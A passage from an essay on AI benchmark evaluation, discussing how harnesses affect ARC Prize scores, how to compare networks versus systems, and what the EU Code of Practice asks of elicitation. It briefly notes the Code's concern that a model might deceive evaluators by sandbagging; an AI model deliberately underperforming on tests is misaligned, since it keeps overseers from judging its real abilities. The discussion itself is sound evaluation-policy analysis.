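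Harnesses differ in what they contribute to a result. The Provider Adapter returns the network's own reasoning, PRO-LONG adds the ability to run code, and the program that replays human moves supplies the entire solution. It is reasonable to credit the network with a success achieved through the Provider Adapter, and plainly wrong to credit it with one produced by the replay program. With PRO-LONG, it seems acceptable either to credit the network or not to, as it did for the invented Model A and its calculator.

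An evaluator can also put a different network into a similar harness. Sol scored only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, so those features can't explain Astra's 99.9% by themselves, although Sol's score was on the public games. If the capability belongs to Astra's network, the network should also do well in other harnesses that keep its reasoning, which somebody could test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same line, reached 100%, but again only with the provider adapter, so the result fits the pattern without testing the prediction.

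The two views lead to different ways of comparing models. Someone who wants to compare networks will hold the harness fixed, but that harness may suit one network better than another. If she instead gives each network the harness in which it does best, she may be comparing the skill of the people who built the harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, while the official score is 30.16%. ARC Prize doesn't verify outside claims like this by default.

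Someone who compares systems avoids that worry, but her ranking can change whenever a company updates its harness, even if every network stays the same. She also needs the cost of each run, because a system can score better by using more attempts or more reasoning. Chollet accepted that different settings for different providers create a "potential parity issue", but was content as long as evaluators report the settings and the cost. That seems right. Both sides can accept the claim that "Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at high effort, for about $19,000".

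### What official rules ask of evaluators

Regulators have to write rules before this dispute is settled. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, its chapter on safety and security requires evaluations with at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Developers must minimise the risk of underestimating a model because they tested it badly, and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The methods it lists include more computation during the test, better harnesses and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

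It also sets two minimum standards for elicitation. The evaluator's methods have to match what people who might realistically misuse the model could manage, and they have to match how the developer expects people to use it, including similar harnesses and tools. For Astra, a result from the Standard harness alone would hardly meet the second standard, since OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning. If a likely attacker could give Astra a code interpreter, the first standard would require a test with one.

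ARC Prize, by contrast, leaves tools off by default. Its stated aim is to reduce false positives, cases in which a system seems closer to general intelligence than it is. The Code is mainly meant to prevent false negatives, cases in which a dangerous model seems harmless. A safety assessor may therefore have to include a tool that ARC Prize would exclude because it might make the model look more capable than it is. Both rules are justified because the two errors do different kinds of harm.

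Each rule therefore gives its users a good reason to prefer some test conditions. Neither rule depends on the claim that its conditions reveal the model's one true level of ability. The Code's requirement couldn't easily support that claim, because state-of-the-art elicitation changes over time. If somebody publishes a better harness next year, a developer may have to test the same network again and report a higher score. The fine-tuning the Code recommends may also teach the model a skill rather than reveal one it already had.
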